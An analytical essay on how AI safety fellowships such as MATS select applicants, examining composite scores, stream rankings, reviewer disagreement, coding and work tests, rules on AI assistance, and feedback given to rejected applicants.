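*B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* covers only empirical applicants who reached stream review and divides them into tenths. According to its text, there is a "strong composite floor" below which applicants "essentially never get ranked". It recommends rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of this group, on the grounds that nobody below that line had a real chance. The analysis's overview lists the floor as one of its most robust findings. The table on the same page contradicts it. "Engaged" again includes work tests and interviews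 as well as rankings.

| Tenth, by composite | Applicants | Engaged | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 58 | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 59 | 39.0% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 56 | 51.8% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 62 | 33.9% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 53 | 62.3% | 28.3% |
| 6 | 61 | 52.5% | 16.4% |
| 7 | 53 | 62.3% | 26.4% |
| 8 | 58 | 67.2% | 27.6% |
| 9 | 57 | 73.7% | 35.1% |
| 10 (highest) | 58 | 70.7% | 37.9% |

Streams ranked 19.0 per cent of applicants in the lowest tenth and 30.4 per cent in the third-lowest, but only 1.6 per cent in the fourth-lowest. The lowest four tenths contain 33 of the 130 ranked applicants. A floor at the 40th percentile would have discarded all 33, and a floor at the 30th would have discarded 32. The headline places the floor below the lowest tenth, which would exclude nobody. A script probably selected the first tenth with more than 5 per cent ranked, which was the lowest, and inserted it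 into a prewritten sentence.

Scores and rankings rise together in the upper half of the table. The jumps lower down are too large for ordinary chance to explain. If the true rate in the fourth tenth were 20 per cent, the chance of finding at most one ranked applicant among 62 would be less than one in ten thousand.

The group probably mixes people who arrived by different routes. Another part of the MATS analysis lists the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who supposedly advanced in the regular way. Their composite scores average 0.06, far below the 1.78 average of rejected applicants, so they cannot have advanced on those scores. Perhaps they qualified through another track, which would also explain why that page gives the cutoff as 0.00.

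The table covers 575 of the 791 empirical applicants who reached the streams. Only 17 of the missing 216 were ranked, so as a group they did worse than the people in the table. None of this supports the idea of a composite score below which applicants had no chance. A low composite made it much harder to reach the streams, but many low scorers who got there found a mentor who wanted them.

### What different streams want

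Some of the disagreement between the composite and the streams comes from streams needing different people, not from error. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams by subject and estimates how strongly each grade was linked to being ranked in each group. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with serious harm. Control and oversight research develops ways to supervise models that may not be trustworthy.

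| Group of streams | Applied | Ranked | Research | ML engineering | Software | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (8 streams) | 604 | 41 | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (11) | 699 | 60 | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight (13) | 627 | 59 | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

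Each number in the last five columns is the change in the logarithm of the odds of being ranked when one grade rises by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) and the other grades stay the same. For interpretability streams, the +1.16 for mathematics means that such a rise makes the odds about 3.2 times as high. The same rise makes them about 1.2 times as high for control and oversight streams, and slightly lower for capability-evaluation streams. The commentary below the table calls the control streams' weight on mathematics "strongly negative", but the table has +0.15.

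The calculation needed all five grades, which only about half of the applicants in each group had, so these estimates are based on fewer people than the table suggests. If as many ranked applicants were excluded here as in the test of the weights, each estimate depends on only 18 to 27 of them. The gap in mathematics between interpretability and the other groups is large enough to be credible even with so few people, and the opposite signs for soft skills may be too. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

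The composite is therefore a single score used for groups with conflicting needs. Mathematics makes up only 7 per cent of it, yet had the strongest link of all with the interpretability streams' choices. A strong mathematician with average engineering skills could have fallen below the cut even though those streams would have wanted to consider her.

The MATS analysis also compares the composite with the order of preference of 25 individual streams that ranked at least five people each. The rank correlations run from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of 0.20, and the analysis concludes that streams "vary substantially" in how closely they follow the composite.

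Mentors may well differ in how they rank people, but most of these lists are too short to show it, because short lists can produce extreme correlations by chance. If a stream ordered five people at random, the correlation would be 0.5 or more in either direction about 45 per cent of the time. Across 25 lists of these lengths, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the actual one is 0.42. The numbers fit a simpler explanation, in which the composite has a slight positive relation to preferences in every stream and the rest of the variation is chance.

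### Applicants a mentor already knew

One mentor had already trained 23 of the Summer 2026 applicants. Of the 14 who fell below the composite bar, 8 were still ranked (57 per cent), almost the same proportion as the 5 of 9 who passed it (56 per cent). Yet the average composite was 2.12 among those who fell below the bar and 2.87 among those who passed.

The MATS analysis says the composite "correctly identified" the 14 as below the bar, which is circular because the composite set the bar. The evidence on whether it was right to place them there is suggestive at most. The mentor had seen these people do research, which provided information that no reader of a CV would have. The mentor may also have favoured former trainees because they were familiar, or because they already knew how the mentor liked to work. The records do not establish who ranked them. With only 14 people, the true proportion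 could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

The case shows that a language model reading application materials and a person who has watched the applicant work can reach very different conclusions.

### When two committees judge the same work

Measuring how much reviewers disagree properly requires sending the same work to separate reviewers with the same instructions. No fellowship is known to have tried this, but NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has done it twice.

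In 2014, two committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers and reached opposite decisions on 43 of them, or 25.9 per cent (from Cortes and Lawrence's table; their text gives 25.0). Each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment on 882 papers submitted in 2021. The committees did not know that another copy of the paper was under review. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 per cent, compared with the 35.1 per cent expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. One committee rejected 50.6 per cent of the papers the other accepted and accepted 14.9 per cent of those the other rejected.

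Carelessness explains only part of this. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what had happened. The reviewers called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48 per cent of the answers, stood by their own committee in 45 per cent, and sided with the other committee in 7 per cent. In some cases one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Even co-authors, who knew the work best, put their joint papers in opposite orders about a third of the time when they ranked them.

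Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's 2014 score into a part shared by all of a paper's reviewers and a part that was the reviewer's own opinion. After they corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers, the two parts were almost equal. If those opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers should have brought the correlation between committees to about 0.75, but it was 0.55. Adding reviewers therefore seems to help less than simple averaging would suggest.

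Acceptance becomes more arbitrary as a process gets more selective. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the 3.1 per cent of papers that committees picked for talks or special mention, 88.8 per cent of one committee's choices would have been missing from the other's. That figure is based on just 54 selections, which committees chose partly for their appeal to a broad audience, so it shouldn't be applied to a fellowship with a similar acceptance rate.

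A rough calculation suggests that two rounds of selection agree less as the acceptance rate falls. Suppose two independent rounds score every applicant, and the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.55, as in 2014. If each round accepts 22.7 per cent, about half of those accepted in one would be rejected in the other, which matches the 2021 result. At MATS's Summer 2026 rate of 5.7 per cent, about 70 per cent would be rejected in the other round. The correlation doesn't come from MATS, so the true figure there could be well above or below 70 per cent.

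The comparison with paper review has other limits. A paper is a finished piece of work, whereas an application is a short account of a person, which probably gives reviewers less to agree on. But MATS applicants can apply to several streams, so one mentor's mistake matters less when others also review them. The language model that graded the composite might grade the same application more consistently than a human reviewer would, though no repeat grading is known. It could also make the same mistake about every applicant of a certain kind, and a second review by the same model would not detect it.

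The experience of people near the threshold does carry over to fellowships. Competent reviewers given the same work and instructions still disagree about middling cases, and a fellowship with few places has many applicants close to its cutoff.

### Whether applications predict performance

Even if selectors agreed perfectly, they could still be choosing the wrong people. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests whether the information MATS had about fellows when they applied is related to their mentor evaluations. It covers the three cohorts before Summer 2026, because fellows in that round had not yet been evaluated. The predictors were coding score, education and background. For the two later cohorts, they also included central reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical skill and motivation.

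R² was 0.08 for 57 fellows in Winter 2025 (7.0), 0.34 for 67 in Summer 2025 and 0.26 for 55 in Winter 2026. The last two exceed the analysis's supposed ceiling of 0.25.

Small samples inflate R², however, so that ceiling may be nearer the truth than the raw values are. The usual adjustment is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1),

where n is the number of fellows and k the number of predictors. The description of the data suggests five predictors in the first cohort and nine in the others. If that is right, the adjusted values are −0.01, 0.23 and 0.12. In Winter 2025, the application data did no better than random numbers would have. In the other two cohorts they probably explained something, but nobody has checked whether a model built on one cohort could predict the next.

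More information about applicants did not improve predictions much. In the MATS analysis, adding the type of referee to the central review scores left R² at 0.18. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

The data cover only people who had already been selected, and the ratings may be poor measures of performance. We therefore can't safely conclude that selectors were choosing almost at random.

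### Range restriction

Range restriction is the distortion that occurs when a correlation is measured only among people who passed a selection. Height helps a great deal in basketball among adults in general, but it matters much less among professional players because nearly all of them are tall. Someone who studied only professionals might wrongly conclude that scouts should ignore height.

Mentor evaluations exist only for fellows. If r is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the spread of the score in the whole pool divided by its spread among the admitted, the standard correction is

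corrected r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the observed correlation is 0.25 and the pool is twice as spread out as the admitted group, the top of the fraction is 0.50 and the square root is about 1.09, which gives a corrected correlation of about 0.46. The score would then explain 21 per cent of the variation (R²) among all applicants, compared with 6 per cent among fellows.

For a selective programme, the applicant pool could plausibly be twice as spread out as the fellows. If MATS took the top 7 per cent on a single normally distributed score, the ratio would be about 2.6. MATS weighed many things besides any one score, so the real ratio is probably lower. The analysis does not include the spreads needed to calculate it.

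The correction also assumes that selectors used only the score in question, but in practice strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a mentor admits anyone whose research and coding grades add up to at least 6 out of 8. A fellow with 2 for coding must have 4 for research, while one with 4 for coding may have only 2 for research. Coding would then look much less useful among the fellows than among all applicants, even if both skills mattered equally. The formula cannot correct for this, and it leaves a correlation of zero unchanged. A programme could test its selection directly by admitting a few people at random from just below its cutoff and comparing their evaluations with everyone else's.

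The NeurIPS papers show a similar pattern. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Range restriction may account for some of the difference, since accepted papers all scored fairly high. A selection process can therefore screen out weak candidates even if its scores cannot rank the people who get in.

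### How good the mentor evaluations are

If the ratings are noisy, no application could predict them well. MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect raises a fellow's ratings in others. Strong fellows may also be strong in most respects. Only a second rater who judged each fellow independently could distinguish these explanations, and the analysis reports no measure of agreement between raters.

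Mentors also use little of the rating scale. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four cohorts. In Summer 2025, half of all fellows scored between 6.56 and 7.75. Because the gap between an ordinary fellow and a good one is so small, a mentor who tends to mark half a point high or low could change a fellow's rank considerably.

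The one independent check on the mentor evaluations is a research plan that fellows write during the programme and reviewers grade. *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between those grades and the mentor evaluations in three successive cohorts. The plan may reflect different qualities than day-to-day research does, but if both measured accurately how good a fellow is, they should agree more than that.

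Unreliable ratings weaken every correlation with them. To estimate the correlation with true performance, one divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between fellows. If the reliability were 0.5, a correlation of 0.25 with the ratings would mean 0.35 with true performance. Correcting that for range restriction, again with a ratio of two, raises it to about 0.60. Someone could therefore get from a nearly useless score to a good one by choosing two numbers that nobody has measured. The corrections show that the low R² values cannot prove that selection is mostly noise, but they don't show that selection works.

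Comparing cohorts does not settle the question either. MATS added some central review for Winter 2026, and the analysis reports no clear jump in quality afterwards. Yet its table shows that the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25 per cent in Summer 2025 to 40 per cent in Winter 2026. The new selection process might have caused the rise, but so might a stronger applicant pool or mentors who rated more generously.

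### A larger study of research admissions

Larger studies have had the same difficulty. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) examined admission to American programmes that train doctors to do research. They used survey data on 4,659 graduates of 80 programmes and records of 593 students at two universities, 70 of whom had left without earning both degrees. For most outcomes, they trained a statistical model on 70 per cent of the people and tested it on the other 30 per cent, a safeguard the MATS regressions seem to lack.

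Grades, entrance-test scores, time between college and the programme, and personal characteristics did not predict how long students took, who dropped out, or who later worked in research. For students at the two universities, the researchers also had the admissions committee's overall score, which took account of essays, references and interviews, but adding it did not improve the predictions. They set the threshold for acceptable prediction at an AUC of 0.70, which the MATS composite would also narrowly miss among applicants who reached stream review.

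Everyone in the study had been admitted, so the committee scores may have covered too narrow a range to show a correlation, as Brass and colleagues acknowledge. That explanation is less convincing for college grades, which ranged from 2.09 to 4.00 in the national data. Comparing only the people with the highest and lowest grades did not improve the predictions.

The study is much larger than anything MATS has, but its outcomes are further from what a fellowship tries to predict. Whether someone works in a laboratory or a private practice fifteen years later depends on money, family and taste as well as research ability. Grades and entrance tests also resemble research less than a self-taught applicant's projects do. The committee scores come closest to a mentor's judgement. Their failure to predict outcomes suggests that experienced selectors with a full file and an interview may still be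 unable to tell which of the people they admit will do best. It doesn't show whether the selectors were right about the people they rejected.

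## Coding tests, work tests and the feedback applicants receive

A test makes an applicant do some of the work that she only describes in her CV and essays. Her result can be better evidence of her readiness than an offer or a rejection, but only if people who do well on the test also do good research and someone tells her how she did.

### What the tests involve

CodeSignal sells standardised coding tests, usually scored out of 600. In the three rounds before Summer 2026, MATS used CodeSignal's Industry Coding Assessment, in which applicants write a program, then extend and rework it. yeedrag, who got full marks, advises practising writing code that is easy to change. MATS moved to a custom version for Summer 2026. By Autumn 2026, applicants were writing evaluations of a language model's output with an AI assistant built into the test, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*.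 For Winter 2027, MATS plans a coding assessment of three to five hours. The separate 20-minute reasoning test covers numerical, probabilistic and spatial problems.

Scores from different CodeSignal tests aren't comparable. London AI Safety Research Labs, another fellowship, uses a CodeSignal test on machine-learning fundamentals, and yeedrag still scored 544 on it after guessing many of the multiple-choice answers.

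In the research-taste exercise, applicants suggest hypotheses about a fictional research situation and decide which follow-ups to prioritize. The exercise took about an hour and a half in Autumn 2026. According to the account from that round, the main aim seemed to be to see whether applicants could reason well without being overconfident or distracted by irrelevant information.

Some streams set longer work tests. Megastream, which Anthropic and OpenAI run together, uses a five-hour take-home exercise in research engineering, the practical work of building and running experiments. Policy applicants may get a writing test. One mentor asked yeedrag for a research proposal, although yeedrag hadn't applied to that mentor. At Astra, Constellation gives applicants the coding test before the work tests and the interview. There, yeedrag also had five hours to form hypotheses about an assigned topic,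 run experiments and prepare a presentation.

Neel Nanda's MATS stream comes closest to asking for real research. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Nanda (2025) told applicants for his 2025 round to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then send him a write-up and a summary of what they had learned. He looks for clear writing, well-chosen problems, technical skill and scepticism about one's own results. He also publishes successful write-ups from earlier rounds.

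SPAR relies mainly on written questions that each mentor sets, followed by an interview if the mentor is interested. Some projects have no questions. SPAR advises applicants who propose an experiment to explain why they would run it, what data they expect and how they would interpret the results. AI Safety Camp also leaves the questions and interviews to its project leads. *Funding case AI Safety Camp* explains that central reviewers had often been unsure how to judge an applicant's fit for a specialised project, whereas leads usually knew whom they wanted.

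### Coding scores, admission and mentor evaluations

The coding test has the longest record of these. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, part of the unsigned MATS analysis, compares test scores from three rounds with admission decisions and mentor evaluations.

| Round | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Rank correlation with the rating |
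|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | 0.02 |

In the first two rounds, "admitted" is a stand-in taken from MATS's records, since the analysis had true offer data only for Winter 2026.

Applicants with higher scores clearly got in more often. Part of that difference may exist because the analysis changed the score of anyone MATS had marked as a cheat to zero. If MATS rejected those people for cheating, the zeros made the score look better at predicting admission than it was. The analysis does not report how many scores were changed.

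Fellows' scores had almost no relation to their mentors' later ratings. The analysis gives no intervals for the correlations in the three rounds, but a standard approximation gives roughly −0.36 to 0.16, −0.40 to 0.05 and −0.21 to 0.25. The combined correlation is about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is very unlikely.

The analysis calls this a robust finding, and its overview recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. But MATS had the scores when it chose these fellows, which can hide a real relationship. Range restriction, which leaves fewer low scorers to compare, is only one of the reasons.

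### How selection can hide a useful score

Suppose nine people apply. Each gets a grade of 1, 2 or 3 in coding and another in research, and no two people have the same pair of grades. Research matters twice as much as coding for the work, so each person's later performance equals her coding grade plus twice her research grade. The selectors weight the two grades equally and admit everyone whose grades add up to at least 4.

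| Coding grade | Average performance, all applicants | Number admitted | Average performance, admitted applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 of 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 of 3 | 7 |

The ordinary correlation between coding grade and performance is 0.45 among all nine invented applicants, but exactly zero among the six who get in. The only weak coder admitted has the top research grade, while one of the strong coders got in with the lowest research grade. The coding grade also predicts admission, with an AUC of 0.83. These applicants reproduce the MATS pattern even though coding skill helps every one of them.

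If research mattered three times as much as coding, the correlation among the same six people would be −0.19, about the same as the Summer 2025 figure. A negative correlation does not necessarily mean that good coders make worse researchers.

However, this is a weak argument for keeping the test. Selectors who ignored coding and took the six people who scored 2 or 3 in research would also have got an average performance of 7. The correlation fell to zero because the selectors gave coding too much weight. MATS may therefore have been right to consider relying less on CodeSignal, even though it can't conclude from its data that the scores are uninformative about applicants in general.

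The mentors' separate ratings hint that something like this happened. In all three rounds, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. The correlations were −0.18, −0.33 and 0.05 for knowledge of AI safety, and all within 0.12 of zero for domain skill and research execution. We would expect this pattern if weaker coders had won their places through knowledge and commitment. We would also expect it if strong programmers generally cared less about AI safety, and the analysis includes no check for that among rejected applicants.

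Summer 2026 should eventually provide a fairer test of the coding score, because the score was not part of the composite that decided who reached the streams. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that the score was modestly related to the streams' choices, with an AUC of 0.61, but that adding it to the composite raised the AUC by only 0.01. According to the analysis's summary of that round, MATS let 14 applicants through to the streams because of their coding scores, and streams ranked five of them (36 per cent), compared with 19 per cent of all empirical applicants at that stage. With only 14 people, the true rate could be from about 13 to 65 per cent.

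A high score is still good evidence that an applicant can write working code under time pressure, but neither a high score nor a low one shows how well she would do as a fellow. In Winter 2026, yeedrag was rejected from MATS with a score of 600, but knew of people who got in with 480 or 500 and heard that the average applicant scored 540.

### The research-taste exercise

The research-taste exercise was optional for streams in the empirical track in Summer 2026, and 393 of the 791 applicants who reached those streams took it. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the grades with the streams' decisions. As before, "engaged" includes work tests and interviews as well as rankings.

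| Grade | Applicants | Engaged | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 76% | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 42% | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 42% | 12% |

Applicants with the top grade were about four times as likely to be ranked by a stream as those with the lowest ordinary grade. But most applicants with the top grade were not ranked, while 25 of the 141 in the two grades below "meets expectations" were. The work test scores of ranked and unranked applicants also overlap. In *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the middle half of ranked applicants scored between 49.9 and 60.1, and the middle half of unranked applicants scored between 44.7 and 55.2.

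The people who took the exercise were a stronger group to begin with. Their composite scores averaged 2.68, compared with 2.25 for those who did not take it, and streams ranked 26 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Even takers with the lowest grade therefore did about as well as non-takers. The figures don't show what grades the non-takers would have got, or how streams would have treated them, if they had taken the exercise.

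Within this group, the exercise predicted the streams' choices about as well as the composite did, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.03), so they may measure different abilities, in which case combining them should predict better than either alone. Adding the exercise to the composite raised the AUC by 0.045, but the interval runs from just below zero to 0.095.

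The streams that used the exercise presumably saw the results, so some of this agreement may come from mentors following the grades. Nobody can yet compare the grades with later research, because the analysis came before the mentor evaluations for that round.

### The take-home exercise and the policy writing test

Megastream sent its take-home exercise to between 80 and 112 applicants in Summer 2026, and 87 completed it. The exercise's designers worked independently of MATS's scoring guides, so *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* treats it as an outside check on the composite. The rank correlation between composite and exercise scores was 0.05 (95 per cent interval −0.17 to 0.26). The correlation between coding-test and exercise scores was 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.36).

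These correlations are very weak for scores meant to reflect technical skill. But all 87 people had already passed several cuts, which probably lowered the correlations. The data are consistent with either no relationship or a modest one, and they don't show which score better indicates research ability.

The stream clearly cared about the exercise, since the six people it made offers to averaged 31.8 and the 80 it rejected afterwards averaged 22.2. Yet about 23 of those 80 were on another stream's list. An applicant could therefore fail one team's demanding work test and be wanted by another team within a few weeks before or after.

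The policy writing test had even less connection with the outcome. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports an AUC of 0.53 for 82 people, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.69, so the test could have been fairly useful or worse than guessing. Ranked and unranked applicants have the same mean score, 3.2, and the same median, 3.5, in the paper's table, although its text elsewhere describes the ranked applicants' scores as visibly higher. The grade for research skills, based on application materials, had an AUC of 0.79. Streams ranked none of the 91 policy applicants with low research grades.

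Employers have studied work tests for much longer. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined earlier research on many hiring methods and estimated a correlation of 0.33 between work-sample scores and job performance, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions. They also argued that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for range restriction. With a correlation of 0.33, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates would be the better worker about 61 per cent of the time. Fellowship tests may predict performance better or worse than that, since research is harder to sample in five hours than many jobs are.

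### Rules on AI assistance

For Winter 2027, MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of the application unless a work test or form explicitly permits it. It monitors for this and may disqualify applicants who break the rule. In 2025, by contrast, Nanda strongly recommended language models for both coding and writing, because he wanted to see how well applicants would do research with the tools they would use in practice. He still rejected write-ups that read like careless machine output. An applicant therefore has to check the rule for each test, even within one programme.

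CodeSignal's *Cheating and fraud* describes a score that flags patterns suggesting AI help, and people review the flags. The company can also record a candidate's video, audio and screen. Not every programme uses these options. The test yeedrag took for MATS banned AI but had no proctoring.

In the research-taste exercise, MATS labelled 24 people as having cheated with AI tools. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as people who exceeded expectations, but streams ranked only three of them. Mentors seem to have discounted the scores without always ruling the applicants out. The analysis does not explain how MATS identified the 24 or whether they could contest the label.

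Machine-written application text was much more common. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* covers 2,104 Summer 2026 applicants whose answers were run through the AI-text detector Pangram. For 772 of them, or 37 per cent, Pangram flagged at least one answer as AI-written with high confidence. On the question most applicants answered, about why they prioritised certain risks, it flagged 430 applicants' answers and classified 1,546 as entirely human-written. Streams ranked 5.1 per cent of the flagged applicants and 9.7 per cent of those whose answers were classified as human-written.

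The gap doesn't prove that anyone punished applicants for using AI. Flagged applicants may have written weaker applications for other reasons, and they also had lower composite scores. Pangram makes mistakes too, and the analysis warns in particular about people who write in a second language and use ChatGPT or Grammarly only to edit. It recommends that MATS make its policy clearer, and the rule for Winter 2027 is clear.

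Lateral Workshop, a smaller programme, reports a similar pattern. This three-day event for experienced professionals moving into AI safety discouraged applicants from using language models but did not ban them. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob writes that applications produced with language models consistently did worse. He thinks the models hurt good applicants most, because they make an applicant's reasoning sound like everyone else's and reviewers may miss her best ideas. This is one organiser's impression, and he gives no figures.

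### What rejected applicants receive

MATS does not promise feedback, but some rejected applicants get a good deal of it. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which compares letters from more than 20 organisations, describes someone who reached the third stage at MATS and received long, personal feedback on their work test, much of it generated by language models, along with a list of resources for their project.

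Other applicants get little or no feedback. The Autumn 2026 applicant felt "decent" about the research-taste exercise but received no score and never learned whether that impression was right.

SPAR's advice page lists an email address for questions but does not offer individual feedback. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, but that some rejections do mean the applicant needs more skills. The collection of letters includes a separate SPAR rejection for the "Top 10%", so at least some applicants learn roughly where they ranked.

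AI Safety Camp has made its best offer of feedback to people who apply to lead a project. In one call for proposals, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, the organisers promised everyone who applied on time at least one individual call, and comments on the proposal as far as the number of applicants allowed. They judged the revised proposal, not the first draft. This suits a self-taught researcher who wants criticism of an idea, but the camp's experience requirement for research leads excludes many beginners. No similar promise to prospective team members is known.

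Several other organisations send different rejection letters to different applicants. ML4Good, which runs short training courses, has seven versions, including some for people who narrowly missed a place or are overqualified. Constellation's letter describes what the organisation looks for and what made past applicants stand out. MARS, a part-time mentored programme, sends further advice about a month after rejecting an applicant.

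Programs can also send emails by mistake. According to yeedrag, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, accidentally invited every internship applicant to the second stage. It sent rejections an hour later and again the following week. An email that contradicts what an interviewer said may be a mistake, so it is worth asking about.

### Why organisers withhold feedback

The most obvious obstacle to individual feedback is the number of applicants. If MATS staff had spent ten minutes writing to each of the 2,077 people who got no offer in Summer 2026, they would have needed about 346 hours, or almost nine working weeks. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, by someone who is starting a fellowship in Lisbon, also identifies capacity as the obstacle. Its author still considers individual feedback the best option for people who narrowly missed a place.

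Feedback may also start a dispute. A commenter on the comparison of rejection letters, with experience of high-volume recruitment, points out that in some countries a written reason could suggest unlawful discrimination. Programmes that reuse tests have another motive to say little, because detailed comments reveal what graders look for. CodeSignal searches public websites for leaked questions and replaces those it finds.

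Sometimes a program may have no useful reason to give a rejected applicant. OSV, which awards fellowships and grants outside AI safety, receives a couple of thousand applications for 30 awards and says many of them are good. In *Why We Don't Offer Individual Feedback On Applications*, it argues that individual feedback usually wouldn't help. If a mentor chose between two equally strong applicants because he preferred one project idea, an explanation might lead the rejected applicant to work on a weakness she doesn't have.

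A programme can still share results it already has. MATS had grades for everyone who took the research-taste exercise, and it could have sent each person their grade and the share of people in every category with almost no writing and without revealing the questions. The British Home Office, a far larger employer, sends candidates their score for each part of the first sift, though it can't provide comments then. It tries to provide written feedback after interviews.

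The same commenter recommends giving more feedback at later stages, because people who get further have invested more and would gain more. At MATS, 678 people reached stream review in Summer 2026 without getting an offer. Giving each of them ten minutes of feedback would have taken 113 hours, a third of the time needed for everyone. Organisers could also describe what strong answers had in common and what weak ones did, as Jacob did for Lateral Workshop's 700 or more applicants. He reported that most unsuccessful applicants had not understood the field's priorities, and that he and his colleagues interviewed nearly everyone who explained those priorities clearly. An applicant can check her own answers against such a description without personal feedback.

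### Which kinds of feedback are most useful

Written comments on a particular piece of work are the most useful feedback if the reviewer knows the subject and has read the work closely. A comment such as "your control experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation" gives the applicant something to check and, if the reviewer is right, correct. Comments from a language model can be useful in the same way, but they shouldn't be mistaken for a mentor's opinion, so an applicant who receives polished, detailed feedback may have to ask who wrote it.

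A score with a percentile comes next, because it shows how she compared with others on the same task. Without the percentile, the score can mislead her. An applicant who got 500 out of 600 on the coding test might think she had done well, but her score would be below the average yeedrag had heard. Even a good percentile helps only to the extent that the test measures something that matters, and there is little evidence that it does.

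The stage she reached is even less informative, because it combines her test results with everything else the selectors considered. But every applicant at least learns which stage they reached.

A form letter usually adds nothing beyond the decision. Almost all the letters in the comparison encouraged people to apply again. Of the two Lisbon templates, one is for people who came close and the other is apparently for people who need much more preparation. Even the second says that the programme turned away people it would have been glad to work with, so kind wording is no evidence of a near miss. Only the first says that the recipient was among the strongest applicants. A specific claim like that is informative when a programme sends several versions, but an applicant who sees only one letter cannot tell what the others contain.

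### Learning from a test without feedback

The best time for an applicant to judge her own work is just after she submits it, before the result can change her opinion. She can write down how likely she thinks she is to get each of the four grades used in the MATS exercise. Excluding people flagged for cheating, 15 per cent of those who took it exceeded expectations, 47 per cent met them, 25 per cent nearly met them and 14 per cent fell below. An applicant who is sure she belongs in the top group should be able to say why her answer is better than most.

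A self-taught applicant should not expect the decision to settle how well she would perform. Among ranked applicants with an ordinary grade, 26 per cent had exceeded expectations, compared with 11 per cent of those who were not ranked. If she started with the average 15 per cent chance of a top grade, the result should therefore change her estimate only a little either way. Her feelings straight after an interview may not be a much better guide. yeedrag felt horrible about how an Astra interview had gone, and then got the offer.

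Her self-assessment will be more useful if she notes how long each part took, where she got stuck, which alternatives she rejected and what she would do with another two hours. After a coding test, she can separate errors of knowledge from errors of speed by writing a similar program a week later without a time limit. If she still can't do it, she needs to learn the material. If she finishes easily, practice under time pressure may be enough. Her notes should cover her own reasoning but not the questions, which the programme may use again.

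An applicant can replace some of the missing feedback by asking someone else to review her work, if the rules allow it. Getting help before the deadline may count as cheating, and showing someone a confidential test afterwards may spoil it for future applicants. If the rules are unclear, she can ask the organisers whether she may share her answers once the round is over. Research proposals and open-ended projects are easier to share than fixed tests because the ideas are her own.

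Nanda designed his task to be worth the time even for people he rejects, and the published examples of successful write-ups make it especially suitable for outside review. An applicant could remove the names from her write-up and two successful ones, then ask an experienced researcher to rank the three and explain the ranking. Coming last would not be strong evidence against her work, since both of the others succeeded. The explanation would matter more than the ranking, and the researcher would have less reason to be polite without knowing which write-up is hers.

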